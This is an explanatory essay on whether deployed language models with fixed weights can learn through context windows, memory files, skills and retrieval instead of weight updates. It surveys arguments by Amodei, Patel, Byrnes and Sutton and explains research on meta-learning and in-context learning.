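# Can in-context learning and external memory replace weight updates?

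## What a deployed model can learn with its weights fixed

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its abilities depend on its weights, the numbers (often many billions) set during training. After a model is deployed, its weights normally stay fixed, even if a user corrects it every day for a year. Users still teach deployed models all the time by putting the lesson into the text the model reads. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough or whether some kinds of learning need a weight update, meaning any change to the weights after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 news article in the publication Transformer, quotes some who see fixed weights as a major bottleneck on the way to general intelligence and others who expect bigger systems of the present kind to be enough.

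Suppose a firm deploys an AI assistant in its accounts department. On the first morning, the assistant needs to learn the fact that the database stores prices in cents, so 1999 in the price column means $19.99. Over the following weeks, it also needs to learn the skill of reconciling disputed invoices the way this firm does. When a customer pays less than the bill, the assistant must compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record, find where they disagree, judge whether the customer has a point, and then issue a credit or press for payment as an experienced clerk at this firm would. Its training will have covered general bookkeeping but could not have taught it this fact or this skill, because both are specific to the firm.

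The cents example comes from a test in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) that asks AI systems 40 questions about a product database. Electronics prices in the database are whole numbers of cents, and all other prices are in dollars. The systems aren't told about this difference, so they have to notice it and remember it.

### Tokens, the context window and fixed weights

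A model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token is usually estimated at three quarters of an English word, but the website AI Toolbox, citing documentation from Anthropic, gives about 0.555 words per token for Anthropic's recent Claude models. The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time, including the reply it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory and gives a size of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's newest general model. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates that to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. An assistant can fill the window quickly, because every document it opens and every database result it receives counts toward the limit. Models also become less reliable as the context grows, an effect known as context rot.

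Developers have reasons to keep a deployed model's weights fixed. A neural network stores what it has learned across shared weights, so training it on something new tends to overwrite something old. Researchers demonstrated this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989, in networks that were tiny by present standards. Mixing old training examples in with the new ones reduces the damage. Fixed weights also make a model easier to control. Transformer points out that if every conversation changed the weights, malicious users could soon train a model to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests done before release may not hold for a model that keeps learning afterward.

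### Four places to keep a lesson

The quickest way to teach the assistant the lesson about cents is to put it in the context window. Someone types the sentence, and the assistant divides by 100 for the rest of the session. This is in-context learning, which means doing a task better because of examples, instructions or experience in the context window, with the weights unchanged. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the idea prominent with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 was given an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples, as many as fit in its 2,048-token window, without any training for the task. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many.

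Worked examples of other trivia questions do not contain the answer to the one being asked, so they must help partly by showing the model what kind of task it is. Brown and colleagues wrote in a footnote that their term "in-context learning" leaves open whether the model learns a new task or recognises one from its training. The difference matters in practice for the invoices, because three worked disputes in the prompt might teach the assistant the firm's method, or might only lead it to recall a similar textbook method.

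The context window empties when the session ends. Long work can overflow it sooner, and the software then replaces the long context with a shorter summary so that work can continue, a process called compaction. The summary can omit a detail as small as the cents.

External memory is text kept outside the model, such as documents, notes and logs. Retrieval means searching that text and placing relevant passages in the context window. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, which appeared in the same month as the GPT-3 paper. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each into a list of numbers that roughly represents what it is about. Their system did the same to each question, found the passages whose numbers matched best, and gave them to the model along with the question.

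They also ran a neat experiment on changing facts. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked who held each one. With the 2016 Wikipedia behind it, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 version it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When they paired the leaders of one year with the Wikipedia of the other, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The researchers had changed the system's facts by swapping a file, with no training at all. (They had, however, trained the model beforehand to make use of retrieved passages, so the ability to read the file was in the weights.)

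An external store remains intact when a session ends, but its weak point is search. If someone asks the assistant for March revenue, the search may miss the passage explaining that prices are in cents because that passage doesn't resemble the question closely enough.

From 2023 onwards, developers built assistants that write such text for themselves. A memory file is a text file that a model writes and rereads to carry lessons from one session to the next. According to Anthropic, each session in Claude Code, its programming assistant, starts with a fresh context window. The software then loads the instructions that people have written and the first 200 lines (or 25 kilobytes) of an index of the model's own notes. Longer notes stay on disk until the model opens them. The files stay the same until a person or the model edits or deletes them. This works well for the lesson about cents, because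 it fits on one line of a file that loads every session, so the model doesn't have to search for it.

The same documentation advises users to put facts in the file that always loads and to move any multi-step procedure into a skill file, which contains written instructions and sometimes code. A guide to disputed invoices could be a skill file. At the start of a session the model receives only each skill's name and description, and it loads the full text if the task seems to match. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee.

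The remaining option is to update the weights. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the task, here past disputes and the outcomes the firm wanted. In 2020 Brown and colleagues wrote that this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task, which may be more disputed invoices than the firm has ever had. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely, so the firm would need a reliable way to score settlements.

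An adapter is a small set of extra trained weights added to a fixed model, most often by a method called LoRA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 block of weights W, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 × 8) and A (8 × 4,096). The model then computes with W + BA. Together, B and A hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. *Transformer* compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook and questions whether any number of sticky notes would turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

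A weight update lasts across sessions and takes up no room in the context window. It is harder to remove than stored text, because the firm can detach a whole adapter but nobody can delete a single fact from the weights.

The CLE Team (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, writes all lasting change of this sort as one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the weights, s is whatever the system stores outside them, e is its experience, and U is the procedure that changes the system based on that experience. In an ordinary deployed model the weights don't change (θ′ = θ), so anything the assistant retains from its first month has to be stored in s.

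How much this limits the assistant depends on what text and weights are each good for. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) says that stored text takes in new items quickly, that the items rarely interfere with each other, and that they are easy to delete. However, the store grows without limit and helps only a little with cases unlike those it records. Weights generalize better to new cases and do not grow, but lessons stored in them can interfere with each other and are hard to remove. The paper argues for using both, and it bases this comparison on existing literature rather than an experiment of its own. If the comparison is right, the assistant should keep the cents in a file and learn at least some of the invoice work through weight updates.

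### Facts, skills and the border between them

Here, a fact is a statement that someone can look up, and a skill is the ability to do a kind of task well on new cases. A tester can check whether the assistant knows a fact by asking for it, such as which unit the price column uses. To check a skill such as handling disputes, the tester has to give the assistant a dispute it has never seen.

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between knowing facts and knowing how to do things, and in people one can be impaired without the other. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, cites work from 1980 in which patients with amnesia still learned and retained a pattern-analysing skill. It also cautions that the mechanisms of human memory may not carry over to AI systems. The human evidence is therefore a good reason to test facts and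 skills separately, but only weak evidence that a model must store them in different places.

The line between facts and skills blurs once somebody writes the skill down. The assistant can look up "If the delivered quantity is short, credit the difference; above $5,000, ask the account manager" like any other statement, but it may still apply the rule badly. The goods may have come in two shipments, or the customer may have accepted a substitute by telephone, and the rule covers neither case. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that the model tries to follow its instruction files but that strict compliance is not guaranteed, especially when the instructions are vague. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which proposes storing skills as patterns of activity inside the network, calls this problem with written guidelines a "text-action disconnect".

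*SoK* (2026), a survey of skills for AI agents, treats skill files as a model's know-how in the full sense, and some benchmark results support this view. On the SkillsBench benchmark, procedures that people had curated raised pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while procedures that the models wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. Text can evidently convey a good deal of skill, provided that the writer already has that skill. The results do not include a model trained on the same material, so they do not show whether a weight update would have done better.

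The comparison with people fits least well when it comes to practice. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes computer models of human problem-solving in which known facts are compiled over time into rules for acting, so the solver no longer has to think them through. A deployed model with fixed weights has no such step inside it, and it reads the guide for its thousandth invoice just as it did for its first. But it can write a small program that matches invoices to deliveries, save it in the skill file and run it from then on, which makes that part of the skill automatic without changing the weights. Judging whether the customer has a valid point is much harder to turn into a program.

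### Four tests for a substitute

To replace weight updates, a method has to acquire the new thing, keep it, build on it, and do so at a bearable cost.

It is hard to show that a model has learned from working at a firm, because a strong model may settle most disputes sensibly using general knowledge alone. Asawa and colleagues therefore measure gain, which is a system's score with its earlier experience minus its score without it. An assistant that scores 80% on its first day and 80% after a year has a gain of zero, however useful it is.

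Keeping a lesson means retaining it after the session ends and after later lessons are learned. Burnell and colleagues distinguish failures of learning, where a system never took something in, from failures of memory, where it took something in and lost it. A good method must also discard lessons that no longer hold. Halfway through the database test, Asawa and colleagues rename tables and reformat columns, and a system that keeps relying on its old notes starts making mistakes.

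Building on a lesson means using it to make the next one easier or better. Suppose the firm's figure in a dispute is exactly a hundred times the customer's. An assistant that has connected the fact about cents with its experience of invoices will suspect a unit error before it writes to anybody, but one that has both notes on file and no habit of connecting them may not. Separate notes can therefore be enough for keeping lessons but not for building on them.

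Text in the context window requires computation every time the model reads it, and it occupies memory on the chip, in the KV cache. A weight update requires data, a training run and new checks that nothing else has broken.

Weight updates do not pass all four tests either, since catastrophic forgetting is a failure to keep what was learned. A substitute only has to do as well as they do. It can also rely on trained weights, because the ability to learn from a prompt comes from training, and the dispute is over what happens after release.

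No single kind of evidence covers all of this. An argument can show what would follow if a model learned well enough in context, but not that any model does. Theory can prove what networks of a given design do under stated assumptions. For instance, *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that text in the context acts on part of the network exactly as a small change to its weights would, but this is not evidence that the change amounts to a skill. Controlled experiments can directly compare putting the same material in the prompt and in the weights, though often with small models and artificial tasks. Benchmarks that run over a series of tasks can measure gain, as long as the tasks contain something the model could not have known beforehand. Field use tests everything at once, at real prices, so it seldom reveals how much of a result is due to the memory.

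## The argument that a general enough in-context learner needs no weight updates

The assistant in the accounts department comes to the firm already able to read a contract, query a database and write a firm but polite letter to a customer who owes money. It lacks only what is peculiar to this firm. People who think fixed weights are enough expect it to read the rest. Their argument has four premises:

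1. (Training) Training gives a model broad skills once, before release, and these skills carry over to jobs it has never done.
2. (Size) What is peculiar to one job is small enough to read.
3. (Reading) Models learn from what they read.
4. (Room) Context windows keep growing, and notes compress whatever does not fit.

Defenders seldom state all four, and they draw different conclusions from them. The strong conclusion is that a model can gain any ability by reading, so a weight update could never give it an ability that reading could not. The weak conclusion is that a model can do most jobs this way between model releases.

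Under the weak conclusion, the firm doesn't need to train anything itself, but it still relies on weight updates because developers keep training new models with better general skills. This conclusion only requires that models can learn by reading when the material is close to their training data. Bookkeeping at a new firm is similar to the bookkeeping in the training data, so the assistant has relatively little to learn. The strong conclusion requires that models can learn any material by reading, however much it differs from the training data and however many stages of learning it takes.

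### Amodei, Lambert and Epoch AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defends the weak conclusion with some confidence and treats the strong one as a possibility. In July 2025 the host of Big Technology Podcast (2025) asked him about models that cannot learn after release. Amodei asked the host to imagine a Nobel-winning biologist who could no longer read a textbook or absorb anything new, and said that ten million such biologists would still make many breakthroughs. His argument is that AI can matter enormously without learning on the job, and it would hold even if models learned nothing from what they read.

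He said that models learn within the context window and that nothing in machine learning rules out a window of 100 million words, which he estimated is roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. The difficulty is running such a model for customers. A window of that size would fill "many of the gaps" but not all, and for the rest he pointed to methods that change the weights.

In February 2026 Amodei discussed the same subject at greater length with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*. He said that present models benefit from the breadth of their training and from in-context learning. Training gives a model more knowledge than he has about samurai, baseball and electronics. He compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". Together the two "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country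 of geniuses in a data center, meaning millions of copies of a system with the abilities of a Nobel laureate. He was not sure of this and said there might be gaps. He was much surer that the two would be enough to earn trillions of dollars.

Anthropic was also working on a single model that learns on the job, and Amodei saw a good chance of success within a year or two. He mentioned a longer context as one idea among several. Anthropic would have little reason to look for the others if it were convinced that learning from context is enough for everything.

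Amodei's view may well be right, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in it. He told the Big Technology host that most of Anthropic's revenue came through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. One set of fixed weights that serves every customer suits that business. If each customer needed its own weights, Anthropic would have to keep and run a separate adapter or model for each, and redo the training at every release.

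Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, puts it less cautiously. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he calls continual learning an "algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that researchers work on it whether or not anybody needs the answer. He says further scaling will give "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". His whole position fits the weak conclusion better than the strong one this quotation suggests, because in his summary of *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* he also expects researchers to solve continual learning eventually and produce a new type of AI. It would hardly be a new type if reading could already do everything it did.

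An essay by the research group Epoch AI on the implications of very long contexts calls them an "angle of attack" on continual learning, which it defines broadly enough to include learning without weight changes. Epoch AI adds that firms would have to digitise the relevant experience, including recent interactions at work, and share it with the model. Models would also have to use long contexts well, and the essay cites a benchmark in which models running a simulated vending machine business sometimes behave erratically and lose large sums well before their context windows are full.

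The essay reported that context windows had been growing thirtyfold a year, but the sizes that companies advertise have not kept growing at that rate. Its example of a modern window was the one million tokens of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.2 has the same. Google had tested a version of the older Gemini 1.5 Pro with ten million tokens and decided against releasing it because of the cost. Patel raised the stall with Amodei in February, along with users' reports of context rot. Amodei blamed engineering, including training models on shorter contexts than they are served with. If he is right, overcoming the stall takes only money and effort, but it has already lasted longer than the essay's premise about growing windows would suggest.

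### How much work fits in a window

The argument assumes that the text from one job is small enough for a model to read. Suppose a job produces 30,000 tokens of text worth keeping each day, or about 22,500 English words. A window of 15 million tokens, only fifteen times as large as today's, would then hold 15,000,000 ÷ 30,000 = 500 days of it, which is long enough for someone new to a job to become competent at it.

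The argument depends on the figure of 30,000 tokens a day. Epoch AI uses the same figure for what a person reads in a working day, then adds 60,000 tokens for thinking, which is six hours at the speed of speech (125 words a minute, or 45,000 words). It rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year. If the model also has to watch the screen, at two images a second and 250 tokens an image, it takes in 500 tokens a second.

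| What goes into the window | Rate | 1 million tokens last | 15 million tokens last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected text | 30,000 a day | 33 days | 500 days |
| All reading, plus thoughts at speaking speed | 100,000 a day | 10 days | 150 days |
| Images of the screen | 500 a second | 33 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |

The same window can hold about one working day of experience or more than a year, depending on the kind of experience. The top rows apply to the accounts assistant, since invoices, orders and emails are already text. The bottom row is closer to the experience of someone who edits video.

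Holding the words of a text is also different from having the skill it teaches. Someone who read a good manual a year ago has forgotten nearly all of its sentences but can still do what it taught. A context window keeps the sentences, but whether the model can then act like a person who has absorbed them depends on the premise about reading, which arithmetic can't settle.

The alternative to keeping everything is to keep notes, which looks more workable at first. Suppose a model has a window of one million tokens and reserves half for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, the notes grow by 10,000 tokens a day and fill the other half in 50 days. The plan assumes that the developer will have released a better model by then, which takes over the notes, condenses them and continues working. Longer documents stay on disk.

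A thousand tokens per task is a generous allowance, because many notes could just point to a document. If a whole day's work adds only 1,000 tokens of notes, half the context window would take 500 days to fill.

Suppose a new model arrives every 50 days and halves the length of the notes it inherits. The total then never exceeds one million tokens, so a window of 1.5 million would always be enough. But every old note is halved again at each release, about seven times a year, so a note of 1,000 tokens shrinks to about eight after a year. Eight tokens are enough to record that prices are in cents, but far too few to explain how to judge whether a customer has a valid complaint about a short delivery.

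A defender can answer that this should happen, because one rule with a few exceptions should replace fifty notes on fifty disputes. That is fair if the model is good at finding the rule. But writing such notes is hard, because the model has to identify what information it has that a fresh copy of itself lacks, and then predict how the copy will interpret the notes.

Developers could train for this. In one proposed scheme, which its proposer has not tested, a model finishes a task and writes notes. A fresh copy then attempts a mix of similar and unrelated tasks with those notes in its context window. Training rewards the notes based on how well the copy does, minus a penalty for length. The unrelated tasks are meant to teach the model when to ignore its notes. The developer does all of this training before release, so it is consistent with the weak conclusion.

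The chain of notes has to last until a better method arrives. In one essay, Patel expects a company to release a partial version of continual learning fairly soon, and human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. If a new model came out every 50 days, the notes would have to be passed on about 36 to 73 times over those five to ten years. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* is more optimistic, suggesting that methods that write new lessons into the weights may be closer than most people assume.

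### The video editor and the codebase

Patel (2025) bases his objection on his experience producing his podcast. In a June essay, he reported spending over a hundred hours building small tools that use language models to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. All of these tasks have text as both input and output. He rated the models five out of ten. They did not get better with practice, and he could only help them improve by rewriting the prompt. His human editors, by contrast, became extremely good over the months by noticing small things about what the audience likes and what excites him.

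He compares the situation to teaching a child the saxophone. The teacher sends a student away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker with no practice. No set of notes, however polished, will teach someone to play this way.

The analogy works well for a skill that the learner has never had. But a broadly trained model is often more like a professional saxophonist who joins a new band and can do a great deal with a page of written instructions. So the analogy applies only where training has left a real gap. Patel thinks training leaves such a gap in editing for one particular audience, and he may be right.

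Despite the analogy, he accepts that a model can learn from what it reads during a session. When he writes an essay with a model, its first four paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites them, its suggestions become good. The model loses what it learned when the session ends, and in his experience compaction doesn't solve this. Claude Code has undone an improvement they had worked hard on together because the summary left out the reason for it. So he mainly disputes the premises that what is specific to a job can be written down at a manageable size and that notes will preserve it.

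In the February interview, Patel asked when an AI would match an editor with six months' experience. Amodei replied that a capable enough system would gather that experience itself by looking at earlier interviews, the history of edits and online comments about each episode, and by asking Patel and his staff questions. He thought the missing piece was skill at using a computer. Patel objected that his text tasks needed no computer skills, yet the models did a seven-out-of-ten job and he could not train them as he would an employee. Amodei nevertheless guessed, at about even odds, that a system able to do the editor's job was one to three years off. In the June 2025 essay, Patel gave 2032 as his own even-odds date.

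The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sided with Amodei in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. He argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks, with some continuing supervision, if it got the same human attention over six months as a new editor and built up extensive notes on tastes and trade-offs. This is a reasonable bet, but he does not report that anyone has tried it, and Patel's hundred hours of tool-building are not equivalent to six months of patient supervision.

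Epoch AI considers the general objection that a written summary loses too much of how somebody does a job. It concedes some of this but replies that a model with a much larger context window needs less summarising. A model could also use idle hours to review recent work and improve its notes. Or it could store the experience as a KV cache tuned by a training process, which would hold far more than a summary. This last suggestion leaves the weights unchanged, but it gives up notes that a person can read and is close to a weight update.

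Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Patel's June essay, thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for the exact podcasting tasks Patel described, and that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy feature. He also thought that in most useful work, something other than a lack of learning on the job was holding models back. This second point supports the weak conclusion, but if a small weight update is the easy way to get a good editor, a firm that wants one has a reason to train the model.

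Programming is the argument's best case. Amodei told Patel that the model's lack of a year's experience at the company is not high on the list of complaints about Claude Code. Patel explained this by saying that software already has an external memory in the codebase, a program's full source text, and that few other jobs have anything like it. Amodei replied that if reading the codebase gives the model what a new engineer takes six months to learn, then programming is a case where learning on the job happened in the context window.

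Both seem right about this, so the question becomes how many jobs have a codebase or could be given one. Mowshowitz answers that people in other lines of work could write more down. But even a codebase is an incomplete memory. The code contained the improvement that Claude Code undid, but not the reason for it. Similarly, an accounts department's records show that the firm credited a customer $400 in March, but probably not that the sales director had promised the credit over lunch.

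Patel also cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers, working in code they already knew well, felt faster with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Perhaps their familiarity with the code was more useful than anything the tool could learn by reading it. Slow tools or time spent checking the output would explain the result equally well, and the study used tools from early 2025. Amodei estimated that in February 2026 coding models sped up the work overall by 15 to 20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier.

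A further objection concerns what AI companies spend their money on. In Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the target is the supply chain of firms that build practice environments for reinforcement learning, where models learn to use a web browser or to build financial models in Excel. If models were close to learning on the job like people, Patel argues, nobody would need to drill these skills in beforehand. (One such firm, Labelbox, sponsored the February interview, so his argument does his sponsor no favours.)

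Amodei answered that the environments are not meant to cover every skill. Early language models were trained on narrow collections of text and generalised poorly. Models generalised well once developers trained them on a broad range of internet text, and he expects the same from a broad enough set of practice tasks. A simpler answer is that millions of jobs use Excel, so training the skill once is far more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it from a manual. This is consistent with the four premises, under which the model needs to learn only job-specific information by reading.

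### A whole new field in the context window

Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, has a more fundamental objection to the premise that models learn from what they read. He starts with programs that keep learning, such as the deep Q network, a 2013 system that begins with random weights, plays an Atari game and keeps adjusting its weights to score better. It becomes good without ever seeing a good player. Byrnes then imagines training a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the moves of such a learner as it improves, and then freezing the transformer's weights. He expects the frozen transformer to imitate the kind of play it has seen, but not to keep improving over the next ten million moves until it plays far better than its teacher ever did, even with all ten million moves in its context window.

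Byrnes's reason is that the original learner improved through millions of small steps, each building on the one before. The frozen copy would have to reproduce the effect of all those steps using only its temporary internal activity. He thinks the only practical way to know where a learning algorithm ends up after millions of steps is to run it, which means changing weights.

His other example, which is closer to office work, is a language model trained on data without any linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) or anything that depends on it. The model then gets a linear algebra textbook in its context window. The test is whether it could answer hard questions that the book does not directly address, and develop the subject further.

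Byrnes expects the model to fail even though a textbook of 200,000 words is about 270,000 tokens, and three copies would fit in a present-day window. A reader can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, and can't understand matrix multiplication without knowing what a matrix is. A person works through the book over weeks, and her brain changes as she goes, so she can understand chapter six by the time she reaches it. The model produces each token in a single forward pass, one run through a fixed stack of layers, and on every pass it processes the whole book with the same weights it had at the start. It has to get from matrices to eigenvectors within that one pass, and the number of layers limits how many steps it can take.

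Critics of the argument reply that a model does not have to do all its learning in one forward pass, since it can write notes to itself. For example, it might work out and write down that a matrix can be thought of as a transformation of space. The whole stack of layers was needed to produce that sentence, but on the next pass the earliest layers can read it and build on it. A chain of such passes has no fixed limit on its depth. On this view, the KV cache, which holds the model's processed version of everything written so far, does much the same job as updated weights.

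Byrnes answers that the textbook very probably contains that sentence already. Adding notes only makes the textbook longer, and the model is no better prepared to understand the longer version. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors, in one pass, to a model that had never encountered linear algebra. Similarly, if a woman sent her finished notebook back in time to her younger self, the younger woman would still have to do most of the work.

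Byrnes's critics reasonably reply that a textbook is written for human readers, whereas reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, try several, and notice when one isn't helping. They admit that present models are poor at this and that the process might be very inefficient. Byrnes admits that a model with a scratchpad can, in a trivial sense, compute anything, because it can follow rules it does not understand, but he thinks no real system would come to understand a new field that way. The disagreement is therefore about what training will make practical, and argument alone can't do much more to resolve it. Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. He also distrusts the published work that trains networks to learn new tasks with their weights fixed, because the networks may have learned only the particular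 solutions they were shown in training.

Even if Byrnes is entirely right, the weak conclusion still holds for most work. He says that future language models might reproduce what a sealed community of human geniuses could do in one minute, but he doubts they could reproduce what it could do in a hundred years, by which time it would have founded new sciences. Six months in an accounts department falls between the two, but it is much closer to the minute in how many wholly new concepts it requires. Some of his critics think the same is true even of AI research, because statistics, machine learning and computer science already have well-developed concepts and plenty of useful work remains that needs no new ones.

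The weak conclusion also holds for new fields, as long as they do not move too fast. If researchers develop a field in 2027 and write it up, the models that train on their papers will have it in their weights. But the argument cannot cover a single model that develops a field over years, building on its own discoveries with no new release in between, and the strong conclusion requires that case.

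### The big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed dispute the premise that training can supply broad skills once. Their "big world hypothesis", described in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, and than any simulator people could build to train one. An agent's knowledge is therefore approximate, and the agent has to keep updating it for the part of the world it is dealing with. Sutton considers the phrase "continual learning" redundant because all learning is continual. He estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

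The big world hypothesis is plausible, and it undermines the hope that a large enough training run could prepare a model for everything. It also casts doubt on the premise that the information specific to a job is small enough to read, since a big world contains a lot of such information. But it implies only that the agent must keep updating something, and changing a memory file every evening is an update. In the CLE Team's formula, this changes s, what the system stores, but not the weights θ. The case for weight updates needs a further premise, that text is too small or too clumsy to hold the approximations an agent has to keep.

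For some agents that further premise is very likely true. Transformer quotes Shibhansh Dohare, a researcher in continual and reinforcement learning, who points out that many academics have all AI systems in mind when they discuss the problem, including robots. A robot meets a far greater range of situations than a system that deals only in text. It also takes in something like the stream of images in the bottom row of the table, which uses 15 million tokens in a working day, and much of what it has to learn, such as how hard to grip a wet glass, can't be put into words. The accounts assistant meets a much narrower range of situations. Its prices, suppliers and tax rules change, but it mostly receives those changes as text.

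Sutton and Javed also founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton says their methods make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Another start-up, Engram, is working on the more ordinary case of office knowledge. Its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, say in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that they want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model knows the company as an employee of several years would. If the weak conclusion is true of most companies, they will have much less need for Engram's product.

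## What theory proves about learning from input alone

Byrnes doubts that a network with frozen weights can do much learning. Most positive theoretical results about what such a network can learn from its input are existence proofs. They show that some set of weights lets a network learn from examples, or that some prompt makes it do a task. A firm that deploys an assistant also needs training to have found those weights, someone to find the prompt, and the model to follow it.

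### Networks trained to learn

Meta-learning means training a network on many related tasks so that it learns the next one more quickly. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) built on work from 2001 with recurrent networks, which carry activations (temporary internal numbers) from one step to the next. At each step, the 2001 network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one. After enough training, it could learn a new function of a familiar type with its weights held constant, because each answer changed the activations, which changed its next guess.

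Wang and colleagues applied the idea to learning from rewards. Their network played two slot machines with unknown odds for 100 pulls, and its inputs were its last choice, the last reward and the pull number. After 20,000 practice games, each with new odds, they froze the weights and tested the network on 300 more. The frozen network lost less to bad choices than two standard algorithms for the problem, though more than the optimal strategy, the Gittins index. Without the reward as an input, it did no better than chance.

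In the same month, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) described a slow algorithm that sets a network's weights over many practice tasks and a fast one that runs in the trained network's activations. With ten slot machines and 100 pulls, the network earned 83.5 on average, against 82.8 for an approximate Gittins index and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins strategy, it matched that strategy's performance. Suitable weights therefore existed, but the slow algorithm had failed to find them.

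Both groups drew their test tasks from the same family as the practice tasks, or a similar one. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) presents evidence that the activations of such a network act as a running estimate of which task it is facing. If so, the network learns a new task largely by identifying which familiar task it resembles, one of the two possibilities that Brown and colleagues left open for GPT-3.

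Byrnes's thought experiment, in which a frozen transformer imitates a learner as it improves, has a small real counterpart. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, including a deep Q network, the program Byrnes starts from, on thousands of small tasks. They saved the learning histories, from the first clumsy attempts to skilled play, and trained a transformer to predict each move from the history before it. They then froze the weights and gave the transformer new tasks with an empty context.

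The frozen transformer explored, found what earned a reward and improved until its play was nearly optimal. In one game, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9 × 9 room. The transformer had seen fewer than 2,000 of the 81² = 6,561 possible arrangements in training. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to learn. Near-optimal learning also required a context spanning two to four whole attempts.

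Byrnes can reasonably reply that these tasks are tiny. The longest test ran for 1,000 attempts of 50 moves each, or 50,000 moves in total, while he has ten million in mind. The agent also has to discover something closer to a fact than a skill in each room, such as where the key is. The transformer needed less experience than the original algorithms, but those algorithms still finished slightly ahead, so the experiment doesn't show a frozen network outperforming the algorithms it learned from. Laskin and colleagues name long tasks as the main limitation, because several attempts have to fit in the context.

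Stale context, like old notes, can mislead a learner of this kind. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) adds that stale context can become useful again if the old conditions return, so deleting it is not always right. The assistant has to judge which of its records still hold, and it can do so only if it learned how in training.

### Gradient descent inside a prompt

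For transformers, researchers can write out a learning algorithm that fits inside the layers. Suppose a prompt contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for the value at x = 3. A statistician might fit the line y = wx by gradient descent, starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1:

w ← w + 0.1 × Σ (y − wx)x

At w = 0 the errors are 2 and 4, so the sum of each error times its input is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. This moves w to 1, and the prediction at x = 3 becomes 3.0. The errors are then 1 and 2, the sum is 5, w becomes 1.5 and the prediction rises to 4.5. The next step gives 5.25. Each step halves the prediction's distance to 6.

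Attention, the operation by which a transformer's tokens draw on earlier tokens, can produce the same numbers without computing w explicitly. It multiplies the query, 3, by each example's x to get scores of 3 and 6. Each example's value is 0.1 times its y, which gives 0.2 and 0.4. Multiplying the scores by the values and adding gives 3 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.4 = 3.0. The same layer also subtracts from each example's y the amount that the line now predicts, leaving (1, 1) and (2, 2). The next layer adds 3 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.2 = 1.5, for a total of 4.5. If the prompt contains (1, 3) and (2, 6) instead, the network produces 4.5, then 6.75, and heads towards 9, so it has learned a different rule with the same weights.

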